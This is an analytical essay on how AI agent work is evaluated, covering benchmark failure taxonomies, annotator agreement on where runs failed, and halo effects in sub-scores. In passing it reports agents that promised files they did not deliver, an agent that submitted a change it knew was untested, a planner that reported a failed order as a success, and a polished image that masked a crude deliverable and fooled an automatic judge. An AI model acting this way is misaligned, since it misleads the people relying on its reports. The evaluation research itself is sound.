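| All four | 644 | 221 (34%) |

The agents had read the constraint before they started, so an unstated rule doesn't explain these 221 failures. When He and colleagues withheld the constraint, the share of working repairs that broke it rose to about 49%. But all four models fixed fewer bugs when told to satisfy a constraint, with drops of 0.7 to 9.9 percentage points. Each model had one attempt per task in each condition, so part of the drop may be due to chance.

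*SWE-Gate* assigns each constraint to one or more categories, so it can also report each model's results by category. When the three stronger models fixed the bug, they satisfied 74% to 82% of the constraints on keeping missing and empty values distinct, but only 46% to 63% of those requiring the repair to cover more cases than the one in the bug report. GPT-5.4-mini was close to GPT-5.5 on constraints about error handling but far behind it on those about escaping special characters. Some categories contain few tasks, so small differences between models in those categories mean little.

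He and colleagues made more use of reviewers' reasons than METR did, since every task starts from one. But they kept only the reasons that a program can test, which would probably exclude much of what METR's maintainers called code quality, such as code that is too long. No maintainer reviewed the agents' repairs, and the constraint came from a different project, whose reviewers had raised it about other code. The 34% is therefore a rate of broken requirements, not a rate of rejection.

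### Why experts preferred a colleague's work

Outside software, there is often no test to run before experts review the work. In *GDPval*, an OpenAI benchmark (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), experts compared agents' work with a human professional's. The tasks come from 44 occupations, including law, nursing and journalism, and their writers had 14 years of experience on average. A grader from the same occupation read the request and its reference files, ranked two or more unlabelled pieces of work, and wrote a detailed justification. Each comparison took over an hour on average.

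The graders judged answers to 220 tasks. For the main results, each model produced three answers per task and three graders judged each answer, for a total of 1,980 comparisons per model. Claude Opus 4.1 did best, with 47.6% of its work rated as good as the human's or better. Grok sometimes referred to itself by name, so the labels did not always hide which model had produced an answer.

Patwardhan and colleagues sorted the justifications by type of failure with an automatic pipeline. The most common reason Claude, Gemini and Grok lost was that they had not followed the instructions. Gemini and Grok often promised a file but did not deliver it, or ignored the data they were given. GPT-5 lost mainly because of formatting and had the fewest problems following instructions. From a win rate alone, OpenAI could have learned that GPT-5 was behind Claude, but not that its layout was a bigger problem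 than its accuracy.

The pipeline gave each loss at most one label, and none when the reason was unclear. A report with wrong figures and an ugly layout is therefore counted under only one of those problems. This also affects how to read GPT-5's result, because a model that makes few other mistakes will lose mostly on formatting even if its formatting is only average. Patwardhan and colleagues report no comparison between the pipeline's labels and human-assigned labels, so small differences between models could come from how the pipeline sorted the losses.

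For GPT-5, the result led to a new prompt that told the agent to convert its documents to images and check them for layout faults before submitting. Black squares had appeared in more than half of its PDF files, and the new prompt eliminated them. The share of PowerPoint files with serious formatting errors fell from 86% to 64%, and GPT-5's win rate rose by 5 percentage points. The prompt also asked for more fact-checking and less padding, so better formatting may not account for the whole rise in win rate. Still, this is the clearest case in these studies of a diagnosis leading to a measured improvement.

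Losing to a professional doesn't make a piece of work useless. Patwardhan and colleagues therefore had other experts rate how serious GPT-5's losses were:

- About 3% of ratings were "catastrophic", meaning harmful or dangerously wrong, such as a wrong diagnosis.
- About 26% were "bad", meaning unfit for use.
- About 48% were "acceptable but subpar".
- About 23% disagreed with the original grader and preferred GPT-5's work.

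The severity rating shows how bad a failure was, which neither the win rate nor the failure types do. A formatting fault, for example, might be a misplaced heading or a page that nobody can read. If we leave out the 23% who disagreed with the verdict, GPT-5's work was usable in over 60% of its losses. But catastrophic errors in 3% of losses may matter more to a hospital than all the subpar losses together, and Patwardhan and colleagues note that their estimates of cost savings don't account for such errors.

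The 23% is also a sign of how uncertain the verdicts are. Pairs of graders agreed 71% of the time, with half credit when one chose a winner and the other a tie. Picking winners at random would give 50%. Professionals may value different things, and their justifications could show whether they saw different faults or weighed the same faults differently. Patwardhan and colleagues sorted the justifications to compare models, but did not publish a comparison of the justifications from graders who disagreed.

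### Freelance projects and the Remote Labor Index

Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, tested agents on larger jobs. They bought 3D models, videos, floor plans and other finished work from freelancers, along with the original briefs, and gave agents the same briefs. The 240 projects had taken people 28.9 hours on average. Evaluators compared the agent's work with the freelancer's and judged whether a reasonable client would accept it. They used a three-point scale (worse, as good, better) and wrote a justification. Three people evaluated each project independently, and the majority decided the result.

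Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed checklists for each project. They switched to an overall judgment after finding that an agent's work could satisfy every item and still fall short of professional standards, particularly in design. This is an argument against relying on sub-scores alone, but not against collecting them, since an evaluator can fill in a checklist and then overrule it.

The best agent at the time, Manus, produced acceptable work on 2.5% of projects. With a success rate this low, the justifications contain most of the information, and Mazeika and colleagues sorted those from about 400 evaluations:

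| Type of failure | Share of agents' deliverables |
|---|---|
| Poor quality | 45.6% |
| Incomplete | 35.7% |
| Corrupted, empty or unusable files | 17.6% |
| Inconsistencies between files | 14.8% |

Unlike in GDPval, one deliverable could belong to several categories, but the shares add up to only 114%, so few deliverables belonged to more than one. This is partly because evaluators were told to stop as soon as they found a flaw that made the work unusable. They took 11.4 minutes on average. An evaluator who couldn't open a video file, for example, couldn't comment on its animation. The counts therefore reflect the flaws that evaluators noticed first, and the corrupted files might also contain a good deal of poor work that evaluators never saw.

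The evaluators' training may also have affected the counts. Mazeika and colleagues had warned them about common faults in AI work, including objects that change appearance from one file to the next. This probably made evaluators better at finding inconsistencies, but also more likely to mention them than faults they hadn't been warned about.

"Poor quality", the largest category, is also the least useful to a developer because it groups together faults that reviewers distinguish in their written justifications, such as childlike drawings made of basic shapes, robotic voice-overs and games with crude graphics. By contrast, "incomplete" covers faults that an agent could check for itself, such as a video that lasts 8 seconds when the client asked for 8 minutes.

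Evaluators agreed on 94.4% of the accept-or-reject verdicts, but two people who each accepted 2.5% of the work at random would agree about 95% of the time. Two further checks provide better evidence. Mazeika and colleagues reviewed every acceptance themselves, and two of them re-evaluated a random sample of 50 projects and found none that evaluators had wrongly rejected.

Evaluators compared agents by judging, for each pair of deliverables, which was closer to completing the project and which had higher overall quality. Their answers matched 56.9% of the time, against 33% for random choices among three options, and directly contradicted each other in only 5.9% of cases. The ranking uses the quality answer only if both agents completed the project. No two agents could both have done so on more than about 2% of projects, so the ranking almost never used the quality answers, even though evaluators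 gave one for every pair. Mazeika and colleagues could have used these answers to report a separate quality ranking without collecting more judgments.

Agents have improved quickly since then. By mid-2026 Anthropic's Fable 5 had the best success rate, 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* leaderboard lists the new models, but its percentages for each type of failure are from 2025 and describe agents that succeeded on at most 2.5% of projects. Newer agents may well deliver fewer corrupted files and fail in subtler ways, but nobody has published new counts of their failures.

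The update includes a few remarks on individual projects. For one bathroom design, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture made with an image generator, but the 3D model it was supposed to show was crude and untextured. An evaluator has to open the model to notice this. The Center for AI Safety thinks such cases explain why its automatic judge, which it had calibrated on older agents, put GPT-5.5's success rate at 17.9% when human evaluators put it at 6.25%. This explanation is plausible, and sorting the evaluators' justifications by type of fault would test it. If it is right, most of the work that only the automatic judge accepted should have faults that are visible only when someone opens the files.

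GDPval and the Remote Labor Index also leave out some of what real clients complain about. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) points out that their tasks are well defined and largely self-contained. An agent therefore isn't penalized for failing to ask a client what they meant or for ignoring the answer, and graders have no reason to write about either.

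## Human annotations of where a run went wrong

People who annotate steps read the whole run, unlike the expert reviewers in the METR and GDPval studies. They usually record the step that caused the failure, the component responsible for it, and the type of error. The component matters because many agents combine several models with separate roles, such as planning or searching the web. In *CUADebug* (2026), a study of agents that operate a computer, annotators also wrote what the agent should have done instead and how confident they were. Annotators for *Fine-MFA* (2026) also described how the error spread through later steps.

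People rarely disagree about whether a run succeeded, but they have much more trouble agreeing on why one failed. In *Latent Failure, Distant Repair*, the lowest agreement on success for any agent was 89%.

### A run with two defensible causes

Suppose a manager asks an agent to order 12 chairs for the Leeds office, to arrive by Friday. The agent consists of a planner, which reads the request, and a buyer, which sees only the planner's instructions.

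| Step | Component | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Planner | Tells the buyer to order 12 chairs "for the office" by Friday, without mentioning Leeds |
| 2 | Buyer | Opens the company's account, which lists a London office (the default) and a Leeds office |
| 3 | Buyer | Puts 21 chairs in the basket |
| 4 | Buyer | Notices the mistake and changes 21 to 12 |
| 5 | Buyer | Places the order with the default address |
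| 6 | Planner | Checks the number of chairs and the delivery date, and reports success |

The run failed because the chairs went to London. One annotator, Ana, marks step 1 and blames the planner, because the buyer followed its instructions. Another, Ben, marks step 5 and blames the buyer, because it saw two addresses and used the default without asking. Both annotators have read every step and have the facts right. They disagree about whether an omission counts as the error when another component could have caught it.

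*LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) defines the cause as the earliest step that introduces a decisive error which nobody repairs before the run ends. This definition rules out step 3, because the buyer corrected the number, and step 6, because the planner only missed an existing error. If an instruction contains the error and the recipient simply carries it out, the instruction is the cause, but if the recipient adds an error of its own, the recipient's step is the cause.

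Ana and Ben can both appeal to this rule. One of Zhang and colleagues' labels supports Ana's view. In a software run, they blame an instruction to write a new parser because it left out connecting the parser to the function that needed it. Ben could reply that the two addresses on the screen gave the buyer a plain warning.

Other studies define their target differently, so their labels aren't interchangeable. According to Zhang and colleagues, *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) looks for the earliest point at which failure becomes inevitable, which would be step 5 if the shop doesn't allow changes to an order. *Failure as a Process* (2026) marks the decisive error, the point after which the agent no longer recovers, and the first visible sign of trouble. *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026) labels every step that contributed to the failure, so steps 1, 5 and 6 could all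 count.

### LongRCA Bench

Zhang and colleagues collected 1,140 failed runs from five existing tests of agents, covering software repair, command-line tasks, travel planning, customer service and web browsing. Travel planning accounts for 60% of the runs. The runs average 156 steps, and half of the labelled causes occur at least 48 steps before the end. An annotator often has to trace a failure back through many steps, most of which only pass on the earlier error.

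Twenty-two master's and doctoral students in computer science annotated the runs, typically spending 30 to 40 minutes on each. They practised on 100 runs first. For each run, they read the task, the full history and the test's verdict, then submitted a role, a step and a written rationale citing evidence from the run. A language model supplied summaries to help them navigate the run, and was instructed not to suggest a cause.

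In the main round, two or three annotators worked independently on each of 294 runs, which gives 310 pairs of submissions. The two annotators named the same role in 66.1% of pairs and the same step in 40.3%.

| Pairs of annotators | Number | Same step | Within 5 steps | More than 20 steps apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 310 | 40.3% | 50.3% | 38.1% |
| Named the same role | 205 | 59.0% | 67.3% | 24.4% |
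| Named different roles | 105 | 3.8% | 17.1% | 64.8% |

When annotators marked different steps, they had usually found different events. Counting marks within five steps of each other as a match raises agreement by just ten points, so most of the disagreement is not about which of two neighbouring steps to mark. When annotators blamed different roles, the median distance between their marks was 42 steps.

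Agreement is much higher on the role than on the step, partly because a run has only a few roles to choose from. If the 294 runs had the same mix of roles as the whole collection, chance alone would produce about 30% agreement on the role and almost none on the exact step. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, would then be roughly 0.5 for the role and 0.4 for the step.

Agreement was even lower in the practice round, at 53.7% on the role and 24.7% on the step. The definition of a cause stayed the same between rounds, so the higher agreement later may have come from experience searching long histories. The practice runs may also have been harder.

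One travel-planning run shows why an error can be hard to annotate. A user wanted a three-day trip for under $1,200. A search tool listed prices for places to stay without saying whether they were per night, and at steps 73 to 77 the accommodation agent recorded five of them as totals for two nights. The test treats them as nightly prices, so the flat the agent eventually chose cost $634, not $317. With $596 for flights, the trip came to $1,230 before food. A checking agent approved the budget, and when it later rechecked the accommodation, it still treated the price as a total for two nights. Near the end, a manager agent corrected a sum in the food budget but not the price of the flat, so an annotator could easily mistake that correction for a repair of the original error.

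Zhang and colleagues labeled step 73, where the agent made its first wrong record, as the error in this run. Step 74, where the agent recorded the flat it later chose, is also a plausible label. The test failed this plan on its common-sense checks and never ran its budget check, so an annotator who started from the official verdict might reasonably have looked for a different error.

### How experts used the rationales

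When annotators agreed on a role or a step, Zhang and colleagues kept that answer. When they disagreed, two experts reviewed the task, the history, the verdict and both rationales. From the rationales, the experts could see which events each annotator had noticed and how the annotator connected them to the failure, which they could hardly have learned from a step number alone.

This should settle many cases. If one annotator blames step 90 and another cites the same error at step 40, the experts can check that the error occurred at step 40 and whether a later step repaired it. But if both annotators noticed the same events, as Ana and Ben did, the experts have to decide how to apply the definition, and another pair of experts might decide differently.

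Zhang and colleagues then re-examined all 1,200 candidate runs and dropped 60 whose cause remained ambiguous or whose labels were invalid or poorly supported. The final labels therefore come with an argument that anyone can check against the run. They could still be wrong, and Zhang and colleagues warn that their agreement figures don't estimate the accuracy of the final labels or show whether independent experts would reproduce them. A second pair of experts could test reproducibility by settling the same disagreements without seeing the first pair's answers.

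The larger uncertainty is in the 747 of 1,041 main-round runs that had only one annotator, and so no disagreement to settle. If these runs resembled the others, a second annotator would have chosen a different step in about 60% of them, or about 450 runs. The final review also covered these runs, but a reviewer who reads a plausible rationale is more likely to accept the annotator's answer than to reach it independently.

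Uncertain labels can still be good enough for some purposes, such as scoring automatic judges. Zhang and colleagues drew one of the human answers at random for each of the 294 runs and repeated this 10,000 times. The same automatic method found the exact step most often every time.

### Marking every error

In *TRAIL*, Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues (2025) had annotators mark every error in a run rather than look for a single cause. The 148 runs came from two agents, one that answers questions using the web and one that repairs software. Four annotators with software engineering experience went through each run one "span" (a recorded call to a model or tool) at a time. For each error, they recorded the span, category, evidence, a description and the impact (low, medium or high). They also rated each run as a whole from 1 to 5 on reliability, security, adherence to instructions and quality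 of planning.

The twenty or so categories fall into three groups:

- **Reasoning errors** include made-up facts, misread tool results, the wrong choice of tool, badly formatted output and ignored instructions.
- **System errors** include missing passwords, timeouts and services that refuse a request.
- **Planning and coordination errors** include forgetting earlier context, repeating tool calls needlessly and drifting from the goal.

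Annotators found 841 errors, nearly six per run. Bad formatting and ignored instructions made up 42% of them. Without the impact ratings, this count could mislead a developer. About 44% of the errors in that group had a low impact, while a rare system failure can end a run, as Deshpande and colleagues point out. But a developer can't tell from a list of six errors which one to fix first to make the run succeed. An early high-impact error may have caused three of the others, or the agent may have recovered from it.

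Deshpande and colleagues describe agreement as high because reviewers changed only 5.63% of spans in a sample of software runs and 5.31% in a sample of web runs. These low rates are weaker evidence of agreement than they seem, because the reviewers were checking existing labels, whereas LongRCA Bench compares annotators who worked separately. Most spans also contain no error, so there was often nothing to change. In total, reviewers changed about 62 of 1,141 spans. If errors were as common in the samples as in the whole collection, about 330 of the 1,141 spans contained one, so reviewers made roughly one change for every five spans with an error.

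The changes were concentrated in categories that require interpretation. In the software runs, made-up facts and needlessly repeated tool calls accounted for more than half of them. An annotator has to judge how many repeated calls are too many, whereas a refused request can be identified from the error code the service returns.

### Finer labels and less agreement

In *How to Interpret Agent Behavior*, Gao, Sun and colleagues (2026) measured how agreement changes as labels become more specific. Their scheme describes what an agent is doing, whether or not it is a mistake. It has 10 actions, such as "reasoning", which divide into 46 sub-actions, such as "inferring", and then into 120 narrow categories, such as "conclude success from evidence". Two people labelled the same 90 quotations from runs.

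| Level of detail | Number of labels | Same label | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action | 10 | 85.9% | 0.81 |
| Sub-action | 46 | 48.4% | 0.44 |
| Narrow category | 120 | 29.7% | 0.27 |

The levels are nested, so two people who disagree about the action can't agree on any level below it. When they did agree on the action, they chose the same sub-action 56% of the time, and when they agreed on that, they chose the same narrow category 61% of the time. The last choice was therefore no harder than the one before it, and agreement on the narrow category is low mainly because disagreements accumulate across the levels.

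Clearer rules help annotators agree. Before the test on runs, two of the researchers labelled sentences about agents taken from research papers, discussed their disagreements for 90 minutes, and wrote rules for borderline cases. Kappa rose from 0.53 to 0.87 for actions and from 0.48 to 0.72 for sub-actions, though the sets had only 15 and 20 sentences. On real runs, kappa for sub-actions was later 0.44, which suggests that rules developed on tidy sentences don't work as well on runs.

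The narrow labels also produce the most useful findings. Gao and colleagues used an automatic version of the scheme and found a failed software run in which the agent noted that it ought to test its change, recognised that it couldn't, and submitted anyway. A developer could act on that, but would learn from the top-level labels only that the agent reasoned, evaluated and executed, which is true of almost any run. In a larger sample, a similar pattern appeared in 4 of 16 failed runs and 1 of 16 successful ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

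In *R³-Bench*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) gave models six problems to solve on one shared budget. They examined the problems that a model missed but could have solved within the budget, judging by its performance on each problem alone. They left out misses with too little evidence, and each remaining miss received one main cause from a short list of seven. When budgets were tight, the most common cause for four of the six models was using the budget on other problems. For a fifth, Qwen3.7-Max, it was attempting the problem too late.

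But these causes overlap. A model that spends nearly everything on the first five problems will also reach the sixth too late, and an annotator who may choose only one cause has to pick between two accurate descriptions. That choice could explain some of the difference between Qwen3.7-Max and the others. A second independent reading would show how often this happens, but it would be a lot of work. Wang and colleagues had ten annotators examine about 18,000 runs line by line, which is already about 1,800 runs per person if each run has one reader.

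Several studies report better agreement on the exact step than LongRCA Bench does. In *CUADebug*, annotators named the same step in 85.8% of runs before discussing them, and the same broad type of error in 94.6%. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, agreement among three experienced developers was 0.72 on the responsible component and 0.64 on the step, using a chance-corrected measure similar to kappa. Shorter or simpler runs may explain part of the difference.

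The method of annotation can also raise agreement figures. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.67 for the step where a run went wrong on its longer runs, but only after dropping every run on which no two of its three annotators agreed. Even then, agreement on the type of error was only fair. In *Failure as a Process*, kappa ranged from 0.78 to 0.94, but the annotators were correcting a draft by Claude Opus 4.6. People who start from the same draft tend to give similar answers, including the same mistakes.

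How much detail to ask annotators for depends on how the labels will be used. A developer comparing two agents needs labels that mean the same thing across hundreds of runs, so a few broad categories are safer. A developer repairing one agent can use a specific, well-argued diagnosis even if another annotator would have chosen a different step. Ana's label suggests that the planner should pass on the full request, and Ben's suggests that the buyer should ask when it sees two addresses. Both changes are worth making, but the developer would miss one of them if the procedure kept only one label.

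### What a quotation can settle

Many of these studies require annotators to support a label with evidence from the run. TRAIL pairs each error with the passage that contains it. A reviewer can then go straight to that passage instead of reading for half an hour, and can see whether the annotator misremembered what the agent did.

A quotation is less helpful for deciding what the passage means. The two people in Gao and colleagues' test saw identical quotations but chose the same narrow category less than a third of the time. In the travel run, the quotation "$317 for 2 nights" proves what the agent wrote, but a reader has to know the test's pricing rule to see the error, and follow the price through another 140 steps to see that the error mattered.

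Omissions are awkward to quote. In the chair run, the planner left out a word, so Ana would have to put the manager's request beside the planner's instruction to show the mistake. An annotator who says that an agent never attempted a problem can only point to the whole run.

The corrections that annotators wrote for *CUADebug* allow a stronger check, because someone can restart the run at the marked step, apply the correction and see whether the agent succeeds. This would reveal a label that has nothing to do with the failure. It would not show whether Ana's or Ben's label is correct, since adding "Leeds" at step 1 and choosing the Leeds address at step 5 would both send the chairs to the right office.

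## Statistical evidence on whether sub-scores measure different things

A low planning score gives a developer reason to rework an agent's planning only if the score measures planning, and it may instead reflect the judges' general opinion of the agent. Nine sub-scores provide nine pieces of information only if they can vary independently. In practice, judges' scores for different qualities tend to rise and fall together, and it is hard to tell whether this comes from the judges or from the agents.

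### The halo effect and the rival explanation

In 1920 the psychologist Edward Thorndike examined officers' ratings of their soldiers. Officers who rated a soldier's physique highly also tended to rate his intelligence, leadership and character highly. For three of the raters, the average correlations of physique with these qualities were 0.31, 0.39 and 0.28 respectively, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect positive one. Thorndike thought these figures were too high and too similar to reflect the soldiers themselves. He concluded that a general feeling about a person influenced the separate ratings, and called this the halo effect.

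Sub-scores may also correlate because good systems really are good at many things. An agent that runs on a better language model will probably plan better, use tools better and explain itself better, so an accurate judge would give it high scores on all three. To demonstrate a halo effect, a researcher has to know how closely the qualities are really related and then show that the ratings are related more closely. *An Examination of Negative Halo Error in Ratings* (Lance, Fisicaro and Lapointe, 1990) cites several studies in which the true correlations were higher than those in the ratings. *Exploring the relationships between first impressions and MMI ratings* notes that a general impression can also be a good guide to a specific quality, in which case removing its influence makes the ratings worse.

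Estimates of halo also depend heavily on the method. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) compares essay scores from people and language models and tries to separate halo from real differences between the essays. Its halo estimates for the same human raters ranged from 0.00 to 0.26 when the statistical model covered only people, and from 0.36 to 0.59 when it also covered language models. The paper concludes that raw correlations between sub-scores are not evidence of halo on their own.

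### Four ways to measure the overlap

*Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work* (2026) reports correlations of 0.45 to 0.74 between pairs of five criteria across 210 attempts at consulting tasks. These correlations suggest that the criteria measure two or three underlying qualities rather than five. Each criterion still contributed to the decision to accept an attempt, though three mattered mainly because a low score on any one of them could block acceptance. Two criteria that usually agree can therefore both be worth recording if the rare cases where they differ decide the verdict.

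Cronbach's alpha summarises the overlap in one number. For k sub-scores,

alpha = k/(k − 1) × (1 − sum of the sub-scores' variances / variance of their total)

If all pairs have the same correlation r and all sub-scores have the same spread, this becomes

alpha = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

Alpha rises with both the number of sub-scores and the average correlation between them. When that correlation is 0.3, alpha is 0.56 for three sub-scores and 0.79 for nine. Alpha also depends on what the judges happened to score. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) warns against treating such a coefficient as a property of the judge, and recommends reporting it with the spread of the totals and the average correlation.

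Factor analysis assumes that a few unobserved qualities, or factors, produce the correlations, and estimates how many factors are needed to explain them. Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026), in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, had 514 people use six chatbots for everyday tasks and rate them on 30 scales. They first tried a model with five factors, but the estimated correlation between "task effectiveness" and "reasoning" was 1.006. A correlation can't exceed 1, so the ratings gave no grounds for treating these as two qualities. They settled on four groups of scales, with alphas of 0.89 to 0.97. They call these values excellent because the scales within a group should all measure the same thing. If the criteria on a form are supposed to measure different things, alphas this high would suggest that they may not.

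Regression can show how well the sub-scores predict the overall verdict and estimate how much weight each one carries. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023), one group of crowd workers marked ten types of error in 900 outputs, mostly from chatbots, while a separate group rated overall quality. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the overall rating most. Factual errors and misreadings of the request counted for much less, and four types of error got no weight. Those four, which included harmful content, were also the rarest, each occurring in under 1% of outputs. The result therefore doesn't show that people don't mind harmful content.

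When sub-scores are correlated, estimates of how much weight judges gave each one are unreliable. If safety and honesty scores have a correlation of 0.95, few runs are high on one and low on the other, and only those runs can show which quality the judges cared about. The margin of error on each weight is about three times as large as it would be with uncorrelated scores. Hosking and colleagues used the Lasso, a form of regression that sets weak weights to zero. When two scores are near-duplicates, the Lasso may keep one and drop the other almost arbitrarily. They checked for this by leaving out each error type in turn, and the other weights barely changed.

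### A panel study of ten agent platforms

Ali, Siddiqui and Zahid (2026), in *A Capability Framework for Evaluating Agentic AI Platforms in Regulated Enterprises*, describe how a global bank compared ten platforms for building agents. The vendors gave live demonstrations, which the bank's staff had helped them prepare. Panels of technologists, subject experts and business staff then scored each platform from 1 to 10 on nine dimensions. The published scores are panel averages, and these are some of them:

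| Platform | Memory | Planning | Protocol support | Ease of use | Total, nine dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H2O.ai | 7.44 | 7.78 | 7.22 | 8.00 | 69.2 |
| Google | 7.57 | 7.71 | 7.86 | 6.00 | 67.1 |
| Microsoft | 7.00 | 7.50 | 8.17 | 5.00 | 63.0 |
| Letta | 7.86 | 7.43 | 6.57 | 6.71 | 61.7 |
| UiPath | 5.00 | 4.00 | 4.20 | 6.40 | 41.4 |
| Squid AI | 3.50 | 3.50 | 3.67 | 3.67 | 32.0 |

Alpha across the nine dimensions was 0.98. Ali and colleagues argue that scores for memory and protocol support (the ability to work with other systems through open standards) should not correlate so closely in products with such different origins. They attribute the correlation to a halo effect from the demonstrations, and think the form measured "roughly one-and-a-half constructs rather than nine".

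A short calculation gives nearly the same answer. If all the correlations are equal, the second formula for alpha can be solved for r:

r = 0.98 / (9 − 8 × 0.98) = 0.84

The next step uses the eigenvalues of the correlation matrix, which show how much of the variation lies along each independent direction. They always add up to the number of sub-scores. Here one eigenvalue is 1 + 8r, or 7.76, and the other eight are 1 − r, or about 0.16 each. The effective number of dimensions is the square of their sum divided by the sum of their squares:

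81 / (7.76² + 8 × 0.16²) ≈ 1.3

The effective number of dimensions would be 9 if the scores were unrelated and 1 if they were perfectly correlated. The correlations are not actually equal, but calculating them from the published scores gives an average of 0.83 and, again, an effective number of 1.3.

A halo effect may well be part of the explanation, but this study would probably have produced a high alpha without one because the platforms fell into two widely separated groups. Five had totals of 61.7 or more, and the other five had 43.0 or less. Any two dimensions on which the strong group beats the weak group will correlate across all ten platforms, even if they are unrelated within each group. In the published scores, the average correlation between dimensions is only 0.33 among the top five platforms and 0.38 among the other five, with alphas of 0.68 and 0.81 respectively.

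This doesn't rule out a halo effect, because comparing similar products lowers correlations whatever their cause. Some of the remaining variation is also uninformative, since random error makes scores move separately too. But a buyer is probably choosing among the top five, and for those products the nine scores may contain more than 1.3 dimensions of information.

Averaging over a panel raises the correlations too. Suppose that planning and memory have a true correlation of 0.9 across platforms, and that each rater's scores contain as much random variation as real difference between platforms. One rater's scores for the two would correlate at only 0.45, but the averages of nine raters would correlate at 0.81. Averaging also cancels out any halo that differs from one rater to the next, but leaves impressions that the panel shared, which a polished demonstration could create.

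Ali and colleagues infer from the decimals in the averages that the panels also differed in size, from about 3 to 10 raters. If one platform happened to get lenient raters, all nine of its scores would rise together. Individual raters' scores would help separate these explanations, but the bank did not keep them.

Ali and colleagues also recalculated the totals with extra weight on some dimensions, and the platforms stayed in the same three tiers. When scores nearly duplicate each other, almost any weighting will produce the same tiers, so this stability adds little evidence that the ranking is right.

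Ease of use is the one clear exception to the overlap. Its correlation with the total is 0.66, while every other dimension's is at least 0.93. The panel gave Microsoft the highest score for protocol support and one of the lowest for ease of use, so its raters could separate two qualities when they saw a difference. Perhaps people can see in a demonstration how easy a product is to use, but have to take its memory or its ability to correct errors largely on trust.

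### Experiments on tone and perceived accuracy

An experiment can get past these problems by changing one quality and checking whether the score for another moves. Hosking and colleagues did this with chatbots from 2023. They gave each model a hidden instruction to sound cautious or authoritative, or no such instruction, and had crowd workers mark errors in the answers. The researchers then checked a sample carefully themselves. Leaving out answers in which the model refused the request, they obtained these rates of factual error:

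| Tone requested | Errors according to crowd workers | Errors according to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Crowd workers found the fewest errors in the authoritative answers, where the researchers found the most. The researchers' percentages are consistent with samples of only 50 to 60 answers per row, so the rise in their column could be chance. But there is no sign that more confident answers really contained fewer errors, as the crowd workers' marks suggest.

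The hidden instructions changed more than tone. For example, cautious answers tended to be shorter, so they made fewer claims that could be wrong. A cleaner test would rewrite only the tone of a finished answer. Researchers could do the same with an agent's run by leaving every action unchanged, making the closing message sound more confident, and checking whether judges' safety scores went up.

Given these results, factual errors may have had a low weight in the regression on overall ratings because people missed most of them, rather than because people care little about accuracy. Errors that people miss can't lower their ratings, however strongly they feel about accuracy.

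The attention check in the first part of the study is closer to a direct test for halo. Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed crowd workers an answer that the same model had written for a different request. Such an answer is irrelevant but no more likely to be false. The crowd workers rightly marked it down for relevance, but they also reported more factual errors and self-contradictions in it, even though the researchers had told them that a correct but irrelevant answer should pass on both counts. Their marks for repetition, refusal and formatting did not get worse, so the bad impression spread to only some criteria. A refusal is obvious, but factual errors take effort to check, and a judge who hasn't checked has little to go on except the general impression.

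### Sub-scores that added information

In other studies, judges did separate the criteria. *Perturbation CheckLists for Evaluating NLG Evaluation Metrics* (2021) collected human ratings of computer-written text for several tasks and found that most pairs of criteria had correlations below 0.5. The highest correlation, 0.76, was between how interesting and how enjoyable a dialogue was. In the Minecraft evaluation by Milani and colleagues, judges scored GoUp's agent well for creating a waterfall but badly for where it placed the waterfall.

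In Petrova and colleagues' main study, 23,404 people compared pairs of chatbots on the four groups of qualities and chose an overall winner. Grok 3 ranked second for task performance but eighth for communication style. A Mistral model ranked second for how smoothly it interacted and twelfth for trust and safety. But participants declared a tie on trust and safety in 65% of comparisons, compared with 10% for the overall winner. Petrova and colleagues suspect that ordinary conversations rarely test safety. If so, the trust and safety ranking depends largely on the minority of conversations in which people reported a difference.

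Sub-scores can also show that two judges reached the same verdict for different reasons. In Zhou, Woo and colleagues (2026), *An Empirical Study of Automating Agent Evaluation*, an automatic judge chose the same overall winner as human experts in 39 of 40 comparisons, but the same winner on plan quality in only 20.

*Warmth and Competence in Human-Agent Cooperation* (McKee, Bai and Fiske, 2022) provides the best evidence that sub-scores can predict something useful. In the study, 501 participants played a game in which two players collect coloured coins. In its basic version, any coin earns a player one point, but taking a coin of the other player's colour also loses that player two points. The researchers trained selfish agents and considerate ones, and made half of them clumsy by replacing about half of their moves with other moves. After a round, participants rated how warm, well-intentioned,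 competent and intelligent their partner was, and the researchers combined these ratings into a score for warmth and a score for competence.

Participants rated agents designed to be considerate as much warmer than selfish ones, and agents designed to be steady as more competent than clumsy ones. In the first study, they also gave fairly consistent ratings when they met the same agent again, so random answering alone does not explain why the warmth and competence scores moved separately.

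In the last of the three studies, 301 participants each played one round with one agent, rated it, and chose whether to play the next round with it or alone. Warmth and competence together explained 24% of the variation in their choices, by a measure for yes-or-no outcomes. The participant's game score explained 10%, and the identity of the agent explained 19%. Each additional point of warmth on the five-point scale roughly doubled the odds of choosing to play with the agent again. In the first two studies, participants said which of two agents they preferred, and the ratings also predicted this preference better than the game score did.

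This may be partly circular. Someone who enjoyed a round and wants another may call the partner "warm" because of that, and the rating would then predict the choice because both express the same liking. But a simple halo effect would raise warmth and competence ratings together, and in the first two studies competence had a negative weight. Of two agents that seemed equally warm, people preferred the less competent one.

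The direct comparisons support the negative weight, which could otherwise have been an accident of correlated predictors. Participants preferred the clumsy selfish agent to the steady selfish one, probably because a selfish partner who plays badly takes fewer of the participant's coins. In the last study, where people chose between the agent and playing alone, competence made no significant difference. The weight of a sub-score therefore depends on the situation and may not carry over from one kind of task to another.

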